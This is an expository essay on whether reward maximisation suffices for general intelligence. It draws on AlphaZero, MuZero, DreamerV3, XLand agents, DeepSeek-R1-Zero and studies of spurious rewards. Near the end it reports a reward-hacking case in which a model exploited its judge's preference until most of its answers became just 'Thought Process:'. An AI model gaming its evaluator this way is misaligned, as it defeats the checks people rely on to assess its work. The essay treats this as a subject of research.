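The first time the door opens, the last press gives $\delta = 1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, so the robot raises $V(s_{11})$ to 1. The next time it moves from $s_{10}$ to $s_{11}$, it gets no reward, but $\delta = 0 + 1 - 0 = 1$, so it raises $V(s_{10})$ as well. Each later pass carries the value one step further back, until the robot expects reward even after the first correct press. With a discount of 0.9 per step, $V(s_{11})$ is still 1 but $V(s_0)$ settles at about 0.31, so the robot also learns to prefer shorter routes. Many programs store a successful attempt and update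 its values in reverse order, so they can learn all 12 presses from one success.

None of this helps the robot open the door for the first time. Until then, every $\delta$ is $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$, so there is nothing to pass back.

A learned model can help before the first success if the environment shows signs of progress. Suppose a light comes on after each correct press. A robot drawn to novelty, like the simulated bird that Singh and colleagues rewarded for trying new things, would learn which key turns on the first light and then look for the second. It would need at most 10 attempts for each press, or 120 for the whole code. Without the lights, the model could only predict that the door would stay closed.

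The robot can learn the code faster still by watching someone else enter it, but someone must already have found it. The reply from Silver and colleagues therefore works best in environments with many clues and competent agents to copy. The natural world often has both, since fruit smells stronger as an animal gets closer and young animals can follow their parents.

### Can reward create anything?

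In the TechTalks essay where he accused the article of circularity, Roitblat also argues that reward can select among actions an agent already produces but can't create new ones. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and find its way by sonar, however useful that would be. Evolution did produce bats, but mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supplied the variants, and reward only selected among them. In AI, Roitblat says, program designers supply the actions.

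This is true of single actions but much less true of sequences of actions. Somebody has to give the robot its ten keys, but it can find the code by trying combinations. Random exploration supplies the variants to select from, as mutation does in evolution. Selection can also build on earlier results, because a robot that has learned to open the door can start trying things on the other side. The objection then becomes that the search may take far too long, as the keypad example shows.

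Roitblat's stronger point is that an engineer can make a lucky choice of an agent's actions and inputs, then credit the reward with something the design supplied. For example, behaviourists trained pigeons to peck a lit disc for grain, and it took many years for anyone to discover that pigeons will peck a lit disc in a dark box without any reward. The experimenters had happened to choose a response the birds were already inclined to make.

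A reader commented below the essay that Roitblat was attacking a straw man, because neither Skinner nor the DeepMind group thinks a brain is blank at birth. Silver and colleagues allow for innate knowledge, such as a newborn gazelle's. But the more engineers have to build in before learning starts, the less useful the learning conjecture is to them.

### The songbird

Byrnes objected in 2021 that a single reward signal can't properly train every part of a brain. He imagined designing a bird that has to learn to sing and is born able to judge its own song. The obvious reward increases with how good the song sounds. This trains the bird to control its voice, but the bird also has to decide when to practise and when to look for food.

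Suppose a bird's reward for singing is its song's score, from 0 to 10, and an hour of foraging is worth 5. A bird whose songs score 2 will go foraging, although it badly needs practice, while one whose songs score 9 will practise all day. If the reward is 10 minus the score, the poor singer will practise, but it will also learn to sing worse. Byrnes proposes sending one signal to the part of the brain that controls the song and a different one to the part that decides whether to practise. He cites research that suggests birds' brains evolved to work this way.

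A supporter of the conjecture can reply that this bird considers only the next hour's reward. If a good song attracts mates later, practice leads to more reward in the long run, and a value function could learn this. But a bird is young only once, and by the time it discovers that a poor song attracts no mates, it may be too late to practise.

A better single signal might be the change in the score since the last song. A beginner that improves from 2 to 4 gets a reward of 2, while an expert that stays at 9 gets none and can go and eat. Singing badly on purpose brings no net reward, because each fall in the score subtracts as much as the next rise adds. However, a beginner that gets stuck at 2 also gets no reward, so it gives up when it should keep practising.

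Byrnes also thinks that some parts of a brain should not learn from reward at all. In his example, a camper wakes up to see a huge spider running towards him. If his whole brain changed to make such frights less likely, he might learn to camp elsewhere, but he might also learn not to notice spiders. Perception needs to learn from something else, such as whether its predictions come true.

Silver and colleagues let an agent learn from its own predictions as long as its overall objective is reward, so Byrnes's disagreement with them is narrower than it first appears. Byrnes said that he would accept a system with several learning signals as a more sophisticated kind of reinforcement learning, although the article hadn't given him the impression that it meant such a system. His examples still count against a simple version of the conjecture, in which engineers send one reward to every part of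 a network and expect the network to develop everything else.

### Does the agent end up wanting reward?

Even if reward trains an agent successfully, the agent may not pursue reward. Turner, who led the work on what most rewards have in common, argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagined a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The AI may later work out what the button does, but by then it has learned to care about clearing up rubbish. It would have a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

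Theorems show that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. A person who never tries cocaine doesn't learn to travel across the world for it. He adds that training selects for anything that reliably goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal that is always the only red object, training favours agents that look for red objects just as much as it favours agents that look for reward.

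Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. AlphaZero instead looks ahead for the move with the best predicted result, so winning is its target in a fairly literal sense.

Critics have argued that the conclusion can fail even for the methods Turner had in mind. Suppose a network chooses between two levers and only the left one gives a reward. A network without memory learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left after the reward moves to the right lever. But if the network can remember its recent rewards, and the reward moves from time to time during training, it can learn to switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls. It will then follow the reward without further training, even though the training method only adjusted a policy.

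Which of these agents training produces matters little for the learning conjecture, because an AI that cares about rubbish needs to see, move and plan just as much as one that cares about reward. The agents behave differently when conditions change, since one that has learned to look for red objects will keep doing so after the goal turns blue. Turner's argument is harder to reconcile with the explanatory hypothesis, because such an agent's abilities serve something that used to bring reward rather than reward itself.

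### Learning to win at board games

Silver and colleagues use AlphaZero as their main practical example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A neural network takes in the position and returns a probability $p$ for each move and a forecast $v$ of the result. The network starts out random, and AlphaZero plays both sides. Before each move it runs 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that look good or that it has rarely examined, and these give it an improved set of move probabilities, $\pi$. The result $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

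$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term brings the forecast closer to the result, and the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to the improved ones. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters, $\theta$.

AlphaZero is rewarded only at the end of a game, but it doesn't have the robot's problem at the keypad. It plays against itself, and when two equally weak players play Go, one of them wins, so even the first random games produce some reward. The opponent then improves along with the agent. If AlphaZero had started by playing randomly against a champion, it would have lost practically every game and learned almost nothing from the results.

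AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to match that. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. During training, it discovered the 12 openings that human chess players use most.

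Silver, Hubert and colleagues say that AlphaZero started with no knowledge of the games except the rules. Roitblat thinks this leaves out most of what its designers gave it. Between them, his essay and the AlphaZero paper list these built-in parts:

- The rules, including which moves are legal, what position follows each move and who has won.
- Inputs and outputs in the form of a grid that matches the board.
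- A method of looking ahead through a tree of possible moves.
- An opponent, in the form of AlphaZero itself.
- The framework of a game with turns, so that it never has to learn not to pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor.
- A limit on the length of a game, and an amount of random exploration that depends on how many moves are usually legal.

Roitblat concludes that AlphaZero's contribution is largely the human intelligence that went into designing it. That seems to understate the role of training. AlphaZero had every part on this list before its first game, yet it played at random. Learning from wins and losses made it a champion. But those parts do determine what it could learn, and Roitblat notes that there is no evidence it could learn even Monopoly.

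Two years later, DeepMind removed one of the largest items from the list with MuZero, which plans ahead using a model it has learned (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

| What planning needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The position after a move | The rules supply it | A learned model predicts what matters about it |
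| The legal moves | The rules supply them at every step of the search | The game supplies them for the current position only, and the network learns to avoid illegal moves further ahead |
| The end of the game | The rules stop the search and give the result | The search can run past the end, and the network predicts the result |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set new records on 57 Atari games. A version designed to learn from less experience played each game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play, and its median score was more than seven times the human score.

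The model is trained only to predict the reward, the eventual result and the best move, so it doesn't have to represent a board. The network can use any internal description that makes those predictions accurate. This partly answers Roitblat's demand that an intelligent agent form its own representations. It also fits the explanatory hypothesis, because the agent learned only what it needed to know about its world to get reward. But people still decided that the agent should have a model, and the game still enforced the rules.

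### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is closer to the keypad than chess is. Players explore a computer-generated landscape, dig up materials and make tools from them. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a stone pickaxe, and then find and smelt iron for an iron one. An agent acting at random will almost never complete all these steps.

DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises using the model's predictions. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; revised version in *Nature*, 2025), it handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first program to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of people playing.

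DreamerV3's designers did help it in other ways. In each game of Minecraft, they gave it a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond, so it could start learning before it had completed the whole chain. They also made blocks break faster than in the ordinary game, because an agent that acts partly at random seldom holds a key down long enough to break one, and they let it craft each item with a single command.

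DreamerV3 learned without recordings of human play, but the list of twelve items, in the order one needs them, gave it a good deal of guidance. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) is therefore only partly right to describe the result as achieved "without any human guidance". The result is weaker evidence for the learning conjecture because somebody who already knew how to get a diamond had to write the list. It supports the explanatory hypothesis rather better, because DreamerV3 learned to recognise trees and find its way through caves without being rewarded for either.

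Its success was also unreliable. *TransDreamerV3* notes that the agent solved the diamond challenge only occasionally and suggests that its memory may be too short for long tasks. Even an agent that completes each stage two times in three will finish a twelve-stage chain in fewer than 1% of its games.

Human examples don't remove this difficulty. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which first learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft and then practised inside its own model of the game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%.

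### One agent for many tasks

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a program can be both general and strong, but only its learning method is general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that beat Stockfish at chess can't play shogi. DreamerV3 likewise learned its tasks in separate training runs. The learning conjecture requires a single agent with many abilities, and DeepMind came closer to that with XLand, a system that generates simple three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them.

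In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a landscape, movable objects, other players and a goal. A goal combines relations such as being near, holding or seeing something, so hide and seek can be defined by giving one player the goal "see the opponent" and the other "don't let the opponent see me". The agent has a first-person view of the world and receives a description of its goal. It gets a reward of 1 at every step where the goal is met, but it never observes the reward, so it has to judge its success from what it sees.

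Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks didn't work. Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything, so the researchers built a system that continually matched tasks to the agents' current abilities. They also trained several generations of agents, each of which started by learning from the previous generation's policies. For the robot at the keypad, the equivalent would be to start with a one-press code and add a press each time the robot succeeds, which again reduces a trillion attempts to about a hundred.

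After training on 700,000 games, the agent got some reward on every test task that a person could solve. It played Capture the Flag reasonably well, although it had not encountered the game in training. When it had no ready solution, it often tried different actions until it detected that it had reached its goal. After 100 million steps of extra training on a new task, it did far better, while agents trained on that task from scratch often failed completely. The extra training took about half an hour of computing, equivalent to about five months of play at normal speed.

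In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) made the worlds less predictable by adding rules that can change from task to task. For example, one rule might make a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they touch and a purple cube appear. Some of these rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. There are more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent, AdA, can attempt a task several times, remember its earlier attempts and observe its own rewards. Like the network with the swapping levers, it can therefore improve during a task without any change to its parameters.

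AdA learned new tasks within minutes, about as fast as people who had practised in the same worlds. The comparison used 30 hand-written tasks that were not part of AdA's training. AdA used no human data, but for its first four billion steps it learned from a teacher, a smaller agent that had itself learned from reward. Those steps alone equal about 17 years of play, so AdA's quick learning followed very long training.

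The team also found that AdA adapted better when it had trained on a larger and more complex range of tasks. This is some of the best evidence for the conjecture's central idea, that richer environments produce broader abilities. It tests the conjecture imperfectly, because each new task also brought a new goal, and Silver and colleagues claim that one reward in one environment is enough. They could answer that AdA has a single reward, for meeting whatever goal it is given, in one very large environment. But people still had to write the language for specifying goals and design the procedure that picked tasks of the right difficulty.

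Within XLand, single agents trained by reward have learned to find their way around, use simple tools, experiment, cooperate and remember what worked. AdA even does better after watching a demonstration. These are small versions of most of the abilities that Silver and colleagues discuss, and they carried over to games the agents had never played. But the test games had the same controls and physics as the training games, and in the 2021 version every object was a cube, sphere, pyramid or slab in one of three colours. Language was almost entirely missing, since the agents could read a goal in a formal code but had no way to say anything. They had never played Capture the Flag, but they already knew how to do everything it required.

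## Do language models count for or against the claim?

The XLand agents had almost no language, whereas a language model begins by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text, most of it written by people. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which developers then train further, often with reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes reward training as central to building language models that reason well. Language models trained in both ways can write software, solve hard mathematics problems and discuss almost any subject, a wider range of abilities than any agent trained from scratch on reward has shown.

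Whether this supports *Reward is enough* depends on which of these claims is in question:

- Reward is necessary: nothing becomes generally intelligent without it.
- Reward is sufficient: in a rich enough environment, learning from reward produces general intelligence with no help from human data.
- Reward helps: a system trained in other ways becomes more capable when developers add reward.

The learning conjecture is about sufficiency. The article's comments on rival methods come close to claiming necessity too.

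### The 2021 verdict on learning from people

Silver and colleagues thought prediction could not be enough by itself, because it gives no principle for choosing actions. They wrote that one might imagine all the abilities of human intelligence emerging from supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce answers or actions that people have supplied, given enough human data. But they argued that such a system could not pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, and might never go beyond what the people in its data already do.

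"Reward is enough" makes a similar argument about offline learning, where a system learns from a fixed record without acting. Such learning may be enough only for problems that the record already largely solves. For example, a huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts can discover which gaps in its knowledge matter and try things that are not in the record.

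The objection to prediction is weaker when the text records people's choices. A model that predicts the next move in a written chess game also picks a move, and if the game is labelled as a grandmaster's win, predicting well means picking good moves. But the model still picks the move a grandmaster would probably play, even when a better one exists.

Base models are also a problem for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. A base model acquired language and a great deal of knowledge by reducing its prediction errors. If these count as abilities associated with intelligence, then some such abilities don't serve reward. A supporter could call each correct prediction a reward, but Silver and colleagues list prediction as an alternative to reward, and anyone can find a reward that fits a behaviour afterwards. A more promising reply is that people developed language and knowledge in pursuit of their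 own rewards, and the model copied the results. That may be true, but it explains the model's abilities by other agents' rewards, while the hypothesis is about an agent maximising its own.

### Reward without worked examples

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran an experiment that helps separate the effects of reward and imitation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began as a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Developers usually train a base model on examples of good answers before they use reward. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

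The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for accuracy, such as getting the right final answer to a mathematics problem or writing a program that passed its tests. The other was for format, meaning putting the reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method compared their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$. Each answer got an "advantage":

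$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer earns a reward of 1 for accuracy, ignoring any other rewards. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

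The robot at the keypad faced the same difficulty. It would be far greater for a model that started out writing random words, since 100 words from a list of 10,000 can form $10^{400}$ sequences. Pretraining removes most of this difficulty. DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in a group of 16 about 93% of the time.

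After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one stage it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often while reconsidering its steps.

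These results are good evidence that reward helps, and they also fit the hypothesis. A solver that checks its work can get hard problems right more easily, and checking became more common even though DeepSeek rewarded only the result and the format. But the same report notes that the base model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Pretraining on this text let the base model produce plausible solutions, and training with reward could then select among them.

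DeepSeek also limited how long the model could reason. At training step 8,200, it doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and the score jumped.

R1-Zero's new abilities were narrower than its mathematics score might suggest. Its answers mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. It scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions exactly, while the finished DeepSeek-R1, which had also learned from examples and from rewards for helpfulness, scored 83.3%. On the AIME mathematics test they scored almost the same, 77.9% and 79.8%. The argument about environments predicts this gap, because a reward for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems doesn't require readable prose.

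### When the base model gets more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reward gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then for one problem

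$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves each problem 5% of the time. After reward training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 5% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts at each, the base model has a more than 99% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model still solves only the first. The trained model is far more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

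Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

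Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model solved 25 of them, and its reasoning was sound in at least one answer for 24 of those. Programming problems are also hard to solve by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

This is evidence against the strong interpretation of R1-Zero's improvement, that reward teaches a model new ways of reasoning. Reward is still useful, because someone who needs the right answer and can't check 128 attempts will much prefer the trained model.

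Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another's answers. After imitating DeepSeek-R1, a base model solved more problems than before, however many attempts it was allowed. Imitation improved that model in a way that reward had not. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned partly from reward, so the comparison doesn't show that reward was unnecessary to the whole process.

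Whether an ability was "already in the base model" depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even a program choosing tokens at random would write a correct solution. An untrained AlphaZero "contained" champion play in the same sense, because random moves will occasionally be the right ones. The finding by Yue and colleagues is informative because they allowed realistic numbers of attempts, usually no more than 1,024.

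### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) got a stranger result in *Spurious Rewards*, where they replaced correct rewards with weak or meaningless ones. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics. Before reward training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
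|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, although a coin toss carries no information about which answers are good. Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the way the model answered questions. Before reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with each of the meaningless rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

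This habit explains only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, increasing the share with code from 65% to 90% would have raised the score by about 8 points, and increasing it to 100% would have raised it by 11.5. Better formatting may account for some of the rest, since rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box added 13.8 points.

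A later version of the paper explains how random rewards can strengthen a habit. The training method uses clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before clipping stops the push downwards. Its upper limit would be 1.08, which is higher than any probability, so clipping never stops a push upwards. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but clipping stops only some of the downward pushes on such tokens, so the model becomes more likely to do what it already does often.

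Researchers disagree about what else is going on:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that results of this kind are unreliable because Qwen's pretraining data may have included the test problems.
- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network, and attributes them to a shift from reasoning to memorised answers.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the memorisation account for its own experiments, whose training data does not appear among Qwen's listed sources. It finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's answers are.
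- Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines in several such papers. They say that a reward-trained model should at least beat the base model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which costs nothing.

Shao and colleagues found that meaningless rewards almost never improved models from the Llama and OLMo families. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most 4.5 points from weak or meaningless rewards on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended. Correct rewards did clearly better. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the effect depends on the starting model and the prompt. In an experiment that trained a model on random tokens with random rewards, adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the outcome.

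Other experiments show that the information in a reward usually matters. Gupta and Joshi summarise a checker's quality as

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is how often it accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ is how often it rejects a right one. A coin toss makes both mistakes half the time, so $J = 0$, and theory predicts that the model will learn nothing useful. Experiments on writing code agreed. In one mathematics study that they review, a general-purpose Qwen model improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, but learned nothing when they reversed half. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%.

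Random rewards are therefore best seen as a control. If random rewards raise a score by 21 points, a researcher who reports a gain of 25 points from a new kind of reward may have learned very little about that reward. This concern applies less to R1-Zero, which started from a different model and gained 62 points, although DeepSeek's report does not describe a run with random rewards.

### Does longer training add anything new?

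Many of the early experiments were short, and a base model might need more than a few hundred training steps to learn something new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. A short training run helped mostly by improving formatting. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they regard as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

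*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reward training on a trillion-parameter model. Early in training, the share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose. That share then levelled off, while its success rate with a single attempt kept rising. The model seems to have first learned to solve more problems, then to solve them more reliably.

Averages can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. This counts against their conclusion that reward training is limited to what the base model can do, but supports their observation that training can narrow the range of problems a model solves.

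Even a newly solvable problem doesn't prove that the model has a new way of reasoning. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. If it is given 1,024 attempts, it has about a 99% chance of failing them all, so the problem looks impossible for it. If training on similar problems raises its success rate to one in 200, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The difference between learning something new and improving at something the model could barely do is then a matter of degree. Whether such improvements can continue, with each new ability making the next one reachable, matters more for the learning conjecture.

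Language models trained with reinforcement learning can stop improving when none of their attempts succeed. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in a simplified world. A model learned a new action only after enough groups of attempts in which that action won, and the researchers could calculate before training how many groups it would need.

Cai and colleagues got past this obstacle by adding a little teaching. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then used ordinary reward training. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Reward training without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. This suggests that reward and teaching work well together, and it counts against the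 claim that reward is enough for models of this size trained this way. But a different way of exploring might have found the same solutions without a teacher.

### Can pretraining count as innate knowledge?

Supporters of the learning conjecture can reply that no animal starts from nothing either. Silver and colleagues allow for innate knowledge like the newborn gazelle's, and say that engineers may supply it in artificial agents. Pretraining could be how engineers supply it.

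This reliance on pretraining is consistent with the article's wording but not with what Silver and colleagues expected. They thought prior knowledge would be limited, partly because useful prior knowledge is difficult to construct, and that richer environments would demand more learning from experience. Pretraining has made such knowledge much easier to construct. Even if every answer R1-Zero wrote had run to the maximum length, its reward training would have produced about 210 billion tokens, or about 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion used in its pretraining. Token count is a crude measure of learning, since reward training raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Still, it would be odd to describe R1-Zero as an agent that learned mainly from reward.

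The defence also makes the conjecture too easy to satisfy if it sets no limit on innate knowledge. If engineers built a generally intelligent machine entirely by imitation, then gave it one afternoon of reward training, it would be a reinforcement learning agent with a lot of innate knowledge. It would therefore count as a success for the conjecture, although reward had contributed almost nothing. To test the conjecture fairly, researchers have to state in advance what the agent knows before reward training, and credit reward only with the abilities it gains during that training.

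Language models also differ from gazelles in that they get their initial abilities from text by people who could already reason. Gazelles got their readiness to run through natural selection, which didn't require any earlier animal to understand lions. A supporter might answer that the article allows agents to learn by watching others, so this text is just part of a rich environment. That answer is reasonable for engineers, who already have the text. But a successful language model would still not show that reward can produce general intelligence where none existed before.

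### A shortcut with a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton accept that human data has produced broadly capable models. But they argue that what machines can learn from it in mathematics, programming and science is approaching a limit, because new theorems and discoveries lie beyond what people already know. They add that a machine that imitates human thought may inherit human mistakes. For example, a model trained on text from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed to act and observe the results to discover its mistake.

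On this view, pretraining is a useful shortcut, but reward is needed to go further. This is weaker than the learning conjecture, because a machine could get most of its abilities from people first.

The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then used reinforcement learning to generate about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Reward let it practise on far more material than people had written. But people had already solved the Olympiad problems, so a high score doesn't show that a system has gone beyond human knowledge.

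The limit on what imitation can achieve may also be higher than Silver and Sutton suggest. A model trained on thousands of authors can combine facts that no single author knew all of, and so solve a problem that none of them could. People can add a machine's checked discoveries to the text that the next model imitates. Models trained by imitation would then keep improving, although something other than imitation would have to supply the discoveries.

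New mathematics is a better test, because a language model can't copy a proof that doesn't exist yet. But when a reward-trained model proves an open conjecture, that doesn't establish that reward was necessary. A base model with the same proof checker and enough attempts might have found the proof too. Researchers could test this by giving both models the same open problems and the same computing budget. If only the trained model succeeded, that would show reward had extended what the model could do within that budget. If both succeeded equally often, the checker and the number of attempts would explain more of the success.

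This route past human data works best where a checker is reliable, which is difficult to ensure even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi point out that a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be the statement people meant. Another language model can be a much worse judge. In one study they review, a model learned to exploit its judge's preference for certain openings, and 94% of its answers became just "Thought Process:". *DeepSeek-R1* likewise reports that good rewards for writing are hard to build, and DeepSeek limited reward training to hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable signal. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards might help by measuring what happens after the machine acts, but sales or exam results can take months to arrive, while a proof checker can often return a result at once.
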